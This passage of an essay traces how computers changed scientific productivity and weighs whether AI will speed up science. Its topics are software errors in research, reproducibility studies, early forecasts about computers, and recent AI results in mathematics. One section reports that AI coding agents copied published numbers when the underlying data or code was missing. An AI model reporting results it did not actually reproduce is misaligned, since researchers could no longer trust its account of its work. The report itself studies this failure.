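Evidence from particular fields could help separate these explanations. If problems are getting harder, each advance should take more effort even where the number of researchers stays flat. If crowding is to blame, the decline should be worst where the number of researchers has grown fastest. American academic chemistry is a useful case because its faculty hardly grew between 1990 and 2009. *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues, 2014) covers chemistry and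 chemical engineering at 147 universities over those years. Research spending rose nearly 70 percent after inflation, while the number of papers rose 168 percent. At the median university, spending per paper fell from just under $60,000 in 1990 to around $30,000 in 1998. In the 1980s, by contrast, papers and spending had grown at about the same rate.

The timing fits the spread of personal computers, automated laboratory instruments and the internet. But the cost per paper levelled off after 1998, when computers were still improving quickly. The database that supplied the counts also grew from 244 chemistry journals to 568. In established journals, the number of papers rose by about 80 percent, not much faster than spending. Chemists may also have begun to divide the same findings among more papers, since universities increasingly judged them by publication counts. Rosenbloom and colleagues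 could not separate this from a real gain in efficiency. Citations grew even faster than papers, which counts somewhat against the idea that each paper contained less, but citations also increase when there are more papers to cite earlier work.

Researchers could test this directly by giving chemists a sample of papers from 1990 and 2009 with the dates removed and asking how much new knowledge each contains. To measure the effect of computing itself, they could repeat the XSEDE method over several decades. If meeting the same extra share of a project's computing needs led to fewer good papers each time, while the number of competing researchers stayed about the same, that would be evidence that the problems were getting harder.

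## Software errors, repeatability and the work of programming

Research output rose far less than computing speed, perhaps partly because people still had to write the programs and find the mistakes in them. In *Computation in Science*, Hinsen argues that computers let scientists study more complex phenomena and more questions at once, but have not sped up progress on any particular problem, because people still take years or decades to turn findings into reliable knowledge. He gives no measurements for this. There is better evidence on how long programming took and how often the programs were wrong.

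### Who wrote the programs

The first Monte Carlo program for ENIAC took about ten months to prepare and less than two weeks to run. Klara von Neumann began working on it around June 1947. The calculations began in earnest on 28 April 1948 and ended by 10 May. Part of the wait was for a team that included Jean Bartik's group of contractors to convert ENIAC to run coded instructions. Before the conversion, each new problem had taken weeks or months to set up, according to Lewis, writing for Los Alamos.

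Haigh and colleagues found the complete program for the second run in Klara von Neumann's handwriting. It has about 840 instructions on 28 pages. Notes in many places trace typical values through the calculation to check what the instructions would do. Many other early coders were women, including Mary Tsingou and Arianna Rosenbluth at Los Alamos.

In 1957 IBM released Fortran, which let scientists write a formula much as it appears in algebra and had the computer translate it into machine instructions. Shared libraries of numerical routines also saved work, because a scientist who needed to solve a set of linear equations could use a tested program instead of writing one.

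These tools also let scientists program without specialists, and many learned as they went. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites a 2014 survey of 417 researchers at British universities, which found that 56 percent developed their own software and that a fifth of those had no training in software development. In a 2025 survey of 868 scientists who program, most said their training was inadequate for the work, according to *scicode-lint* (2026).

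Universities now also employ research software engineers, whose main job is to build and maintain scientific programs. Their careers are insecure, partly because of how science is funded. In *The third pillar* (Skuse, 2019), the astronomer Simon Portegies Zwart says it is relatively easy to get money for a new program but almost impossible to get it for improving an old one, however many people use it. Old programs do need improving, as researchers at Imperial College London found with Fluidity, a program from around 1990 for the safe transport of radioactive material. They extended it to simulate oceans and the Earth's mantle, and the program accumulated so many hidden assumptions that, as one of them complained, changing a single detail broke the whole thing. The team eventually rewrote it.

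### Nine programs, one set of data

*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes the best-known tests of scientific software. In the first, Hatton used automatic tools to search millions of lines of code for misuses of the programming language. The code came from programs in regular use in some 40 fields. In the Fortran code, he found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines. Such a fault may never affect a result, so the count shows only how much could go wrong.

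His second test compared the results of different programs. Oil companies look for oil by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes, which computers then process in a long series of steps. Because the companies competed, they had each written their own software for the same published methods. Hatton and his collaborator Andy Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data and used a 46-page document to fix every setting. The packages agreed to within 0.001 percent after reading in the data, but to only about one significant figure by the stage when a geologist would have looked at the results.

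| What differed | Significant figures of agreement |
|---|---|
| Only the rounding of single-precision arithmetic | 6 |
| Same package on different computers | 4 |
| Same package as its developers kept updating it | 1–2 |
| Independently written packages | 1 |

Differences between computers alone reduced agreement by only two significant figures, so most of the disagreement came from the software. Each time Hatton and Roberts reported a specific discrepancy to the developers, the developers found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021) reprints their original summary, in which the average difference grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code. A single processing step typically took about 5,000 lines.

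One common mistake was to start counting from the wrong number, such as labelling the first sample one instead of zero. If samples are four milliseconds apart and sound travels through the rock at 3,000 metres a second, this error puts every layer six metres from its true depth. Hatton removed such shifts before he compared the packages, so they do not appear in the table. He warned that the remaining differences could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

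Hatton thought other fields were probably no better, because seismic software had fewer faults than average in his first test. But he had compared results in only one industry, whose companies kept their programs secret from each other. In a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, he acknowledged that researchers had studied the number of defects much more than their effect on results.

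### A mirror-image protein

A single software error can mislead a field for years. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a bacterial protein of a type that helps cells resist drugs. The group used its own software for this paper and four more. All five structures were wrong because the program had switched some of the data, which in effect reversed a sign.

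The crystallographer's sum shows why one sign matters so much. If the sign of the phase *φ* is reversed for a wave of height *A*,

*A × cos(2πhx + φ) = A × cos(2πh(−x) − φ)*

The right-hand side is the correct wave at −*x*, the same distance on the other side of the starting point. The same is true of every wave, so the whole map comes out as its mirror image. The heights of the waves do not change, so the wrong map still matches the brightness of the spots in the X-ray pattern.

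Some biologists doubted the structures from the start because biochemical evidence pointed to a different shape. Nobody had another complete structure to compare them with until September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published one of a related protein. Chang then traced the problem to his software and retracted the papers, which other researchers had cited 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

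### Seven years of supercooled water

Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0°C. In the early 1990s Gene Stanley of Boston University proposed that at low enough temperatures it has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. By 2011 two groups had simulated water at these temperatures using the same model of the water molecule. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two liquids, but David Chandler and his student David Limmer at Berkeley found one, and argued that Princeton's second liquid was ice that had not finished forming.

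Both groups used Monte Carlo simulations. To produce each new arrangement, the Berkeley program gave the molecules starting velocities, simulated their motion for a short time, and then accepted or rejected the result. In *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2013), Limmer and Chandler estimated that this was 10 to 1,000 times as efficient as moving one molecule at a time. They described the starting velocities as having the usual spread for the chosen temperature, but the program set them in an unusual way, by swapping the velocities of atoms between pairs of molecules.

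Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) recounts how the Princeton group found this out. By 2013 they had repeated their own calculation with half a dozen methods and suspected an error in the Berkeley program, but their requests for the code went unanswered for more than two years. Limmer said he was willing to share it but had nobody to help prepare it for outsiders. In 2016 Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request", and the Princeton group asked again and appealed to the journal's editors. Once they had the code, Jeremy Palmer, who had worked on Princeton's simulations, needed about a week to identify three or four places where a mistake might be. Testing them took a few months.

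One of the tests compared the temperature calculated from how fast the molecules spin with the temperature calculated from how fast they travel. The two are equal in a correct simulation, but they differed in the Berkeley program. Its molecules behaved as if they were tens of degrees too hot, and a second liquid can't exist at that temperature. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), a conference summary, reports that the same program showed two liquids when it used standard velocities.

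Chandler died in 2017. Limmer still maintained that the swap was not necessarily wrong, but other groups have confirmed the Princeton result, settling how the model behaves. Evidence about real water came later, from an experiment that placed the point where the two liquids become indistinguishable at about 210 kelvin, or −63°C (*Experiment closes in on a second critical point of water*, Physics Today, 2026).

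Less dramatic errors of this kind persist. *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water* (2025) finds that the time steps used in most simulations of water also upset the balance between kinds of motion and lower the temperature at which the simulated water is densest.

### Rerunning published programs

Several teams have tested large amounts of research code by rerunning it. Many of the programs were notebooks, files that combine code with explanations and results.

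| Trial | Programs run | Ran without error | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebooks from biomedical papers | 10,388 | 12% | 8% |
| Notebooks on GitHub, a code-sharing site | hundreds of thousands | 24% | 4% |
| Files in R, a statistical language | about 9,000 | 26% | not compared |

The biomedical figures come from *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* by Samuel and Mietchen (2024), who found 27,271 notebooks but ran only those whose listed software dependencies could be installed automatically. The GitHub percentages come from *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility*. The R files come from *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* by Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022), who found that none of the files used R's testing libraries.

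Most of the failures are weak evidence about whether the science was right, because they typically came from missing software or from file locations that existed only on the original researcher's computer. When Trisovic and colleagues used a program to fix the most common problems automatically, the share of files that ran rose from 26 to 44 percent. In a small trial reported in *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), better instructions and a ready-made computing environment cut the number of errors from 65 to eight.

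A successful rerun is weak evidence that a result is correct. Even the uncorrected Berkeley program reproduced its published results. Rerunning a program can reveal missing files or a misreported number, but finding a flaw in the method takes a different program or an experiment.

### What organised checking achieved

In 2016 Kurt Lejaeghere and dozens of colleagues systematically compared 15 programs that physicists and chemists use for density functional theory. They calculated how the energy of 71 pure crystals changes as the crystals are squeezed or stretched. All the programs used the same approximation for the exchange–correlation energy, so any differences had to come from the programs and their numerical shortcuts. Results from the recent programs differed about as little as those from high-precision experiments do, but older methods agreed less well.

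The contrast with Hatton's result is encouraging, though crystals of a single element are an easier test than a long chain of seismic processing. The developers could also compare answers openly and fix what was wrong, which the oil companies could not. The programs' agreement shows that they solve the same equations correctly, but they still share the errors of the approximation they all use.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

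Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that a model of a natural system could not be validated even if its program had no errors. As Hashagen quotes them, such systems "are never closed" and the results of models are "always non-unique". Scientists can never measure everything that affects an aquifer, for example, and more than one model will fit the measurements they have.

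A simple rule for water moving through rock shows the second problem:

*flow = permeability × pressure gradient*

Suppose geologists measure a flow of 6 units but cannot measure the permeability and gradient, whose product is the flow. A permeability of 3 with a gradient of 2 fits the data, and so does a permeability of 2 with a gradient of 3. If pumping then raises the gradient by 1, the first model predicts a flow of 9 and the second a flow of 8. Oreskes and her colleagues accepted that agreement with observations can support a model, but concluded that models are mainly useful for guiding further study.

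Modellers reply that no scientific theory could meet this standard, since evidence never proves a theory true, and that they only claim to measure a model's accuracy for a particular purpose. Weather forecasting supports their reply, because the atmosphere is an open system, yet forecasters learn how far to trust their models by checking predictions daily. The original argument is stronger where nobody can check the prediction in time, as with the movement of buried nuclear waste over 10,000 years.

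### Programs written by AI

AI systems can now write much of this code. O'Brien and colleagues analysed 527 accounts, collected in the summer of 2025, in which researchers described one time they used AI for programming and how they judged the result. The researchers said they ran the code in 53 percent of the accounts, but they mentioned automated tests in only 3 percent and review by another person in 2 percent. Their confidence in their own judgement was not reliably related to which checks they reported. Some may have done more checks than they reported, but the habits resemble those that Trisovic and colleagues found in code written before these tools existed.

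AI is already good at some of the repair work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, on the data and code from 54 papers. Anthropic's Claude Code correctly reproduced 93 percent of 221 results, and OpenAI's Codex reproduced 62 percent. Claude Code fixed every missing package and wrong file location it met, the same faults that stopped so many programs in the earlier trials. The comparison with those trials somewhat favours the agents, because people had already reproduced nearly all the results.

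Ten of the results could not be reproduced because data or code was missing. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code was right only 63 percent of the time and Codex 90 percent, because they tended to copy the number from the paper. An agent that copies published results would have confirmed Chang's structures.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that the slow part of the work is moving from writing code to verifying it, and the evidence so far fits this. Klara von Neumann's program took months to code. AI shortens that kind of work, but researchers will produce more untested programs unless they also check more. Automatic tools catch many ordinary bugs, but *scicode-lint* points out that they miss mistakes in scientific method, such as testing a statistical model on the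 data used to fit it.

AI also makes it much easier to follow Hatton's advice to check each computed result with at least one independently written program. He warned that even independent programs can produce the same wrong result, and two programs written by the same AI model are less independent than two written by rival oil companies. Researchers who rely on such programs will still need checks from outside the code, like the second protein structure that exposed Chang's error.

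## What early forecasters expected of computers

Several people who built or used the first electronic computers predicted in writing what the machines would do for science. They were mostly right about which problems computers would help with, but much less accurate about when. They also badly underestimated how many computers people would want.

### Equations and storms

In 1946 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who had overseen ENIAC for the Army, argued that the study of non-linear equations had reached a deadlock, especially for moving fluids. They thought fast computers could break it by calculating solutions case by case, and that these solutions would give mathematicians hints for new theory. They did not predict when this would happen. The same problems influenced the computer they were designing. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic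 computing instrument* (Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, 1946) begins its discussion of how much memory the computer needed with equations for quantities that vary through space and time.

This forecast has held up well, although turbulence has been harder. Four years after it was made, Charney's group computed its first weather forecasts. In 1965 Zabusky and Kruskal found solitons by studying numerical solutions, much as von Neumann and Goldstine had hoped.

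Von Neumann also wanted to control the weather. The idea came from Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the electronics company RCA, who proposed it in an October 1945 paper. As Fleming describes the plan in *The Climate Engineers*, computers would predict the weather accurately, and a rapid-response force would then break up or divert storms by pouring oil on the sea, lighting fires or setting off bombs. Von Neumann replied to Zworykin that he agreed completely and that "perfectly practical amounts of energy" would be enough.

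The two men presented the plan to a dozen meteorologists in Washington on 9 January 1946. The meeting was meant to be secret, but the *New York Times* carried a detailed account two days later, according to a history of the British weather service quoted in All Our Yesterdays' *January 9, 1946* (2026). Weather Guys' *Did the notion of numerical weather prediction turn out as originally expected?* (2017) calls weather control the main motive for the first computer forecasting projects in the United States and Britain, with accurate prediction as a side benefit.

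The plan relied on the atmosphere being unstable, so that a small push in the right place could grow into a large change. Fleming quotes von Neumann as saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Fleming gives no source, so the wording is doubtful. The plan faced the same difficulty that Lorenz later found in long-range forecasting. A small measurement error grows as fast as a deliberate push of the same size, so by the time the push had moved a storm, nobody could say where the storm would otherwise have gone.

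In *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*, von Neumann (1955) looked ahead to 1980 and expected people to be intervening in the climate within a few decades. The largest attempt to use weather as a weapon did not depend on computers. From 1967 to 1972, the US military flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over Southeast Asia to turn enemy supply routes to mud. Officials later said they could claim at most a 10 percent increase in local rain, and could not verify it. Governments had mostly abandoned the grander schemes for modifying the climate by the mid-1970s, according to AIP's *Climate Modification Schemes*.

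At least one official, Francis Reichelderfer, was cautious at the time. He headed the US Weather Bureau and had called the 1946 meeting. Ten years later he told the National Academy of Sciences that the question was whether weather control was practicable, not whether it was possible. People could already change a cloud with dry ice, but they could not predict what the cloud would do next.

### Half a dozen computers

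Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's Mark I, is famous for supposedly doubting that the world needed many computers, but accounts differ on the number. Aldighieri and Malpassi quote him as saying in the late 1940s that there would never be enough work for more than one or two. Today in Science History's *Howard Hathaway Aiken Quotes* has a version from 1947 in which six computers would be enough for the entire United States, and notes that the book it comes from cites no source.

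The historian I. Bernard Cohen checked the documents and, in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (1998), confirms that Aiken once said one or two computers would suffice, but finds that he was talking about a special kind of use and not the whole country's needs. By 1952 Aiken was describing the low estimate as a past belief, saying that "originally one thought" half a dozen large computers hidden away in research laboratories would be enough (Wikiquote's *Howard H. Aiken*). He certainly knew that scientists were short of computing, since he had written in his 1937 proposal for the Mark I that some problems were out of reach "not because of theoretical difficulties, but because of insufficient means of mechanical computation".

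Half a dozen computers was a sensible estimate for the calculation people were already doing. If a person takes seven seconds per addition, Nordhaus's figure, ENIAC could add as fast as 35,000 people. Six such machines could have matched 210,000 people, while the Mathematical Tables Project had employed about 450. But as calculation became cheaper, people found far more of it to do. American universities alone had installed about 2,200 computers by 1971.

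Goldstine later wrote that the crowded computing conferences of the 1940s had made the huge latent need for computers obvious. Hindsight may have influenced his recollection. A history on the website Antique Computer points out that he wrote this 25 years afterwards, when computers were cheap and almost everywhere.

Aiken was more clearly wrong about what computers would have in common. He said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations had the same basic logic as one for making out department-store bills. A reader commenting on *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) defends him by noting that manufacturers kept offering separate "scientific" and "business" instruction sets for years. Von Neumann, by contrast, wanted general-purpose logic machines that could switch between tasks and even play chess, according to Invention & Technology's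 *How Von Neumann Showed The Way*.

### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the boldest forecasts in a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and a journal published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the talk. Simon and Newell said that computers had so far mostly handled well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. They believed that computers could now take on the rest by using heuristics, or rules of thumb, as people do.

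Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had some evidence for their forecasts. A program they had written with J. C. Shaw could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another group's program played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were still very few, then made four predictions for the next ten years.

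| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Partly in 1976, fully by 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed test |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them | Did not happen |

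The last prediction was more specific than it often looks. Conversable Economist's extract ends at "qualitative statements", which would cover almost any theory, but the original sentence continues "about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon and Newell's chess forecast was off by 30 years. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level. If they were 1,200 Elo points behind the world champion, closing the gap would take about five tenfold increases in computing, at the 242 points per tenfold increase that Thompson, Ge and Manso estimated. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that would take 25 years, until 1993. Simon and Newell could not have made this calculation, because nobody had yet measured how chess programs improved with computing speed.

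The forecast about theorems took longer still. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. A computer checked well over a thousand cases, but Appel and Haken had devised the argument. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP itself found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that was much less famous than the four-colour problem.

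Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The prize problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids, which belong to the field that von Neumann and Goldstine had called deadlocked 80 years earlier. Simon and Newell had been right that a computer could do such work, but it took 59 years longer than they predicted.

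### An article from Bell Laboratories

In 1977 the journal *Science* devoted an issue to what its editor called the electronics revolution. It included "Computers and research", an article by William Baker and six colleagues at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. Physics Today's *The future of computational science—in 1977* (2013) finds that they got a great deal right.

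Baker and his colleagues expected computers to improve scientific publishing. They also thought computers would change the ideas scientists came up with, because a complicated idea is useless unless someone can work with it. In their words, computers had "significantly expanded the domain of tractable complexity". They had in mind complex subjects such as ecology, psychology and economics, as well as longer calculations in physics.

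The Bell group gave no dates, and it had an easier task than the forecasters of the 1940s because scientists had been using computers for a quarter of a century and it could extend trends it had already seen. The breadth of its forecasts is still impressive for a year when the Apple II and two other early personal computers had only just appeared.

### Right direction, wrong date

Whenever these forecasters set a deadline, they expected too much too soon. Simon and Newell allowed ten years, von Neumann was thinking of the decades up to about 1980, and the NASA engineers of 1975 expected computers to begin replacing wind tunnels within about a decade. The forecasts that look best today, from von Neumann and Goldstine and from Bell Laboratories, had no deadlines. This makes the forecasters' record on direction look better than it is, because an undated forecast can stay open until it comes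 true.

The dated forecasts also all came after a computer had done something impressive on a small scale, or seemed about to, and the forecasters wrongly assumed that the rest would mainly take more speed or more programming. Meteorologists also needed better equations and observations, and aircraft designers needed better models of turbulence. Simon and Newell thought they had the elements of a theory of how people solve problems, but that theory covered much less than they supposed. Simon was no more cautious in 1965, when he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

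By contrast, forecasters underestimated how much people would use computers. Almost all the machines of the 1940s did arithmetic, so forecasters naturally estimated demand by counting the arithmetic that needed doing. Yet by 1967 most of the American life scientists who used computers were using them to analyse data, and in the 1980s scientists used networks such as BITNET to find and keep collaborators. Some people had foreseen some of this. Zworykin wanted computers to process vast amounts of weather data, and in 1945 Vannevar Bush imagined a desk that would store and link a scientist's papers, though on microfilm. But none of the 1940s and 1950s forecasts about electronic computers described here included scientists using them to write to each other.

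### The forecasts people remember

These cases are not a fair sample, because people repeat forecasts that were badly wrong or remarkably accurate, and sometimes make the wording more memorable. Alvarez was largely correct to doubt that automatic scanning of bubble chamber film would arrive in time to matter, but his forecast makes a poor anecdote.

Modern collections have the same problem. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Simon and Newell's chess forecast and includes only predictions that failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five, one of which had come true. Anyone who relied on such lists would conclude that AI is always overhyped, a view Muehlhauser (2016) had already encountered often enough to investigate.

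A fairer test is to ask many people the same questions in advance and score all the answers. Todd did this in October 2026, mostly with forecasts made in surveys and panels over the previous 18 months, and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

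The largest forecasting error concerned the kind of achievement that Simon and Newell had predicted for 1967. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, 28 years after OpenAI announced a solution to such a problem. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

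In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to assuming that growth would be linear. A test score that starts at 2 percent and doubles every six months reaches 32 percent after two years, but someone who sees it rise from 2 to 4 and expects two more points every six months will forecast only 10.

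Forecasts over shorter periods did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

Most forecasters in Todd's review also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

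## Whether AI will follow the same timetable

Computer weather forecasts became useful eight years after the first demonstration, while protein simulation took more than thirty. Slow machines explain only part of those delays. Scientists also needed time to find better equations, write programs, collect measurements and convince each other. AI will follow a faster timetable only if it can shorten that work too.

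### The argument for speed

The best-known case for a fast timetable is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, counted from the arrival of "powerful AI". By this he means systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment and run as millions of copies.

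Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major new tool or insight a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of the CRISPR sequences in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use the system to edit genes.

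Physicists published an algorithm in 1953 that most Bayesian statisticians did not adopt until 1990, although they already had fast enough machines in the 1980s. A program that had read both fields' papers might have suggested the algorithm to statisticians much sooner. Early computers took over arithmetic, but AI also takes over some of the reading, programming, conjecture and proof.

Hindsight weakens this argument, because people remember the neglected ideas that worked and forget equally plausible ones that would have wasted years of laboratory work. Amodei himself doubts that AI could bring a century of progress in one year. Cells grow at their own speed, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

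He expects clinical trials to become faster because many are slow only because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs depends on how large an effect it has to detect:

*patients needed ∝ 1 ÷ (size of effect)²*

A drug with twice the effect can be tested in a trial with about a quarter as many patients. But to show that it prevents a disease for ten years, doctors still have to wait ten years, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

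### The argument that the rest of science sets the pace

Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, replies that reading and analysis are not what holds up most biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Researchers then wait for ethics approval, for patients to enrol, for mice to breed and age, and for reviewers to read the paper. He applies a rule from engineering called Amdahl's law:

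*new duration = old duration × (share sped up ÷ speedup + remaining share)*

As an illustration, if reading and forming hypotheses took up 5 percent of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast would shorten the project by just under 5 percent.

Blekhman's example of a real speedup is Capable, a company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It achieved this mostly by rebuilding the laboratory, with its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. This resembles David's account of electric motors, which raised productivity only after owners redesigned their factories.

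Amdahl's law underestimates the speedup if AI also reduces the number of experiments. Boeing came to need far fewer wind tunnel tests, partly because engineers had already used computers to reject poor designs. If AI could reject poor drug candidates as reliably, a project would spend less time in the laboratory even though each experiment took as long as before.

*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further than Blekhman. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. They think the growth in papers may be one reason progress has not sped up. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous, and a young researcher who needs publications has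 little reason to risk years on an unusual idea. If they are right, writing papers faster would not speed up science, because writing them is not the bottleneck.

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that AI will improve predictions without improving theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well and corrected errors by adding more circles to the model. Greater accuracy would not have led them to put the Sun at the centre. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an experiment in which a neural network trained on 10 million orbits predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity.

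The essay's evidence for a slowdown is weaker than its worry about theories. AlphaFold does not rate as disruptive on one of the measures the essay cites, which is based on citations. A reader on the EA Forum also objected that the essay assesses the chatbots of July 2025, while company leaders are predicting the effects of far more capable systems. Events have partly supported this objection, since AI now solves research problems as well as helping people write papers.

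### Six differences between the two technologies

| | Early computers | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 18 years to reach every university in the American sample | A network login for public models |
| What it starts from | Equations that scientists already had | Patterns learned from data and text |
| How errors show | Sometimes absurd numbers, sometimes plausible ones | Usually plausible answers |
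| Checking | A day for a weather forecast, years for some protein structures | Quick for formal proofs, slow for claims about nature |
| Programming | Months for a new problem | AI writes much of the code, but people must still test it |
| Bottleneck relaxed | Arithmetic | Reading, programming, analysis and some reasoning |

Access is AI's clearest advantage over early computers. Oregon State's faculty once travelled to Los Angeles to debug programs, whereas a researcher at the university can now use a new model on the day it is released. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than the year before. But some of the best tools remain private. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an Anthropic employee proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with internal versions of the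 company's Claude models.

Not all the other differences favour AI. A physicist in 1950 could write down an equation and compute a case that nobody had measured. A model that learns from data needs many measured or computed examples first, and it may fail on cases unlike them. Its mistakes are also harder to notice, because one false step in a fluent argument is less obvious than a simulation that puts a cup of coffee at −85°C.

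### How AI compares with simulation

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collects 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. In each comparison, researchers tested AI against either traditional statistics or scientific computing, which includes simulation, on the same task. They reported how well each method performed and how much computing it used.

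| Result for AI | Against statistics | Against scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

In papers that gave figures, AI took on average about ten times as much computation as statistical methods but about 1/600 as much as scientific computing. One neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times as fast as the standard method, but its average error was 22 percent, compared with 18 percent for the standard method.

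AI has improved most in comparisons with scientific computing. It was both better and cheaper in 22 percent of them before 2012 and in about half in 2020–24, though it still performed worse in 41 percent in the later period. Its results against statistical methods have hardly changed for nearly a decade.

The share of cases in which AI was both better and cheaper than older methods also varied by field. It was 38 percent in Earth and space science and 22 percent in physical modelling, even though researchers in both fields compared AI with nearly the same mix of older methods. In the life sciences it was 8 percent.

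These results probably make AI look better than it is. Researchers are more likely to publish a comparison in which their new method does better, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite evidence that they often compare it with weak alternatives. Only about half of the comparisons gave numerical costs. The study covers AI only as a way of analysing data, so it does not measure how much AI speeds up the rest of a scientist's work.

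### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has changed faster than any field did after the arrival of computers. djbinder reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026, and thinks this has no precedent in the history of science.

In early October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the about 4,000 open problems it had given its model. It counted 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate in *On mass-produced math* that the computing cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

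Mathematics suits AI partly because many answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems for which a program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a square table with 668 rows, filled with +1 and −1, in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are far too many possible tables to search them all, but testing one takes about 150 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. Mathematicians can also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of OpenAI's results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14.

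Understanding the proofs takes longer. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes receiving an AI proof of a problem they had once failed to solve. Although the problem was in their own research area, they could not see the intuition behind the proof and decided it would be easiest to prove the result again themselves. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's results but has no doubt that uses would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

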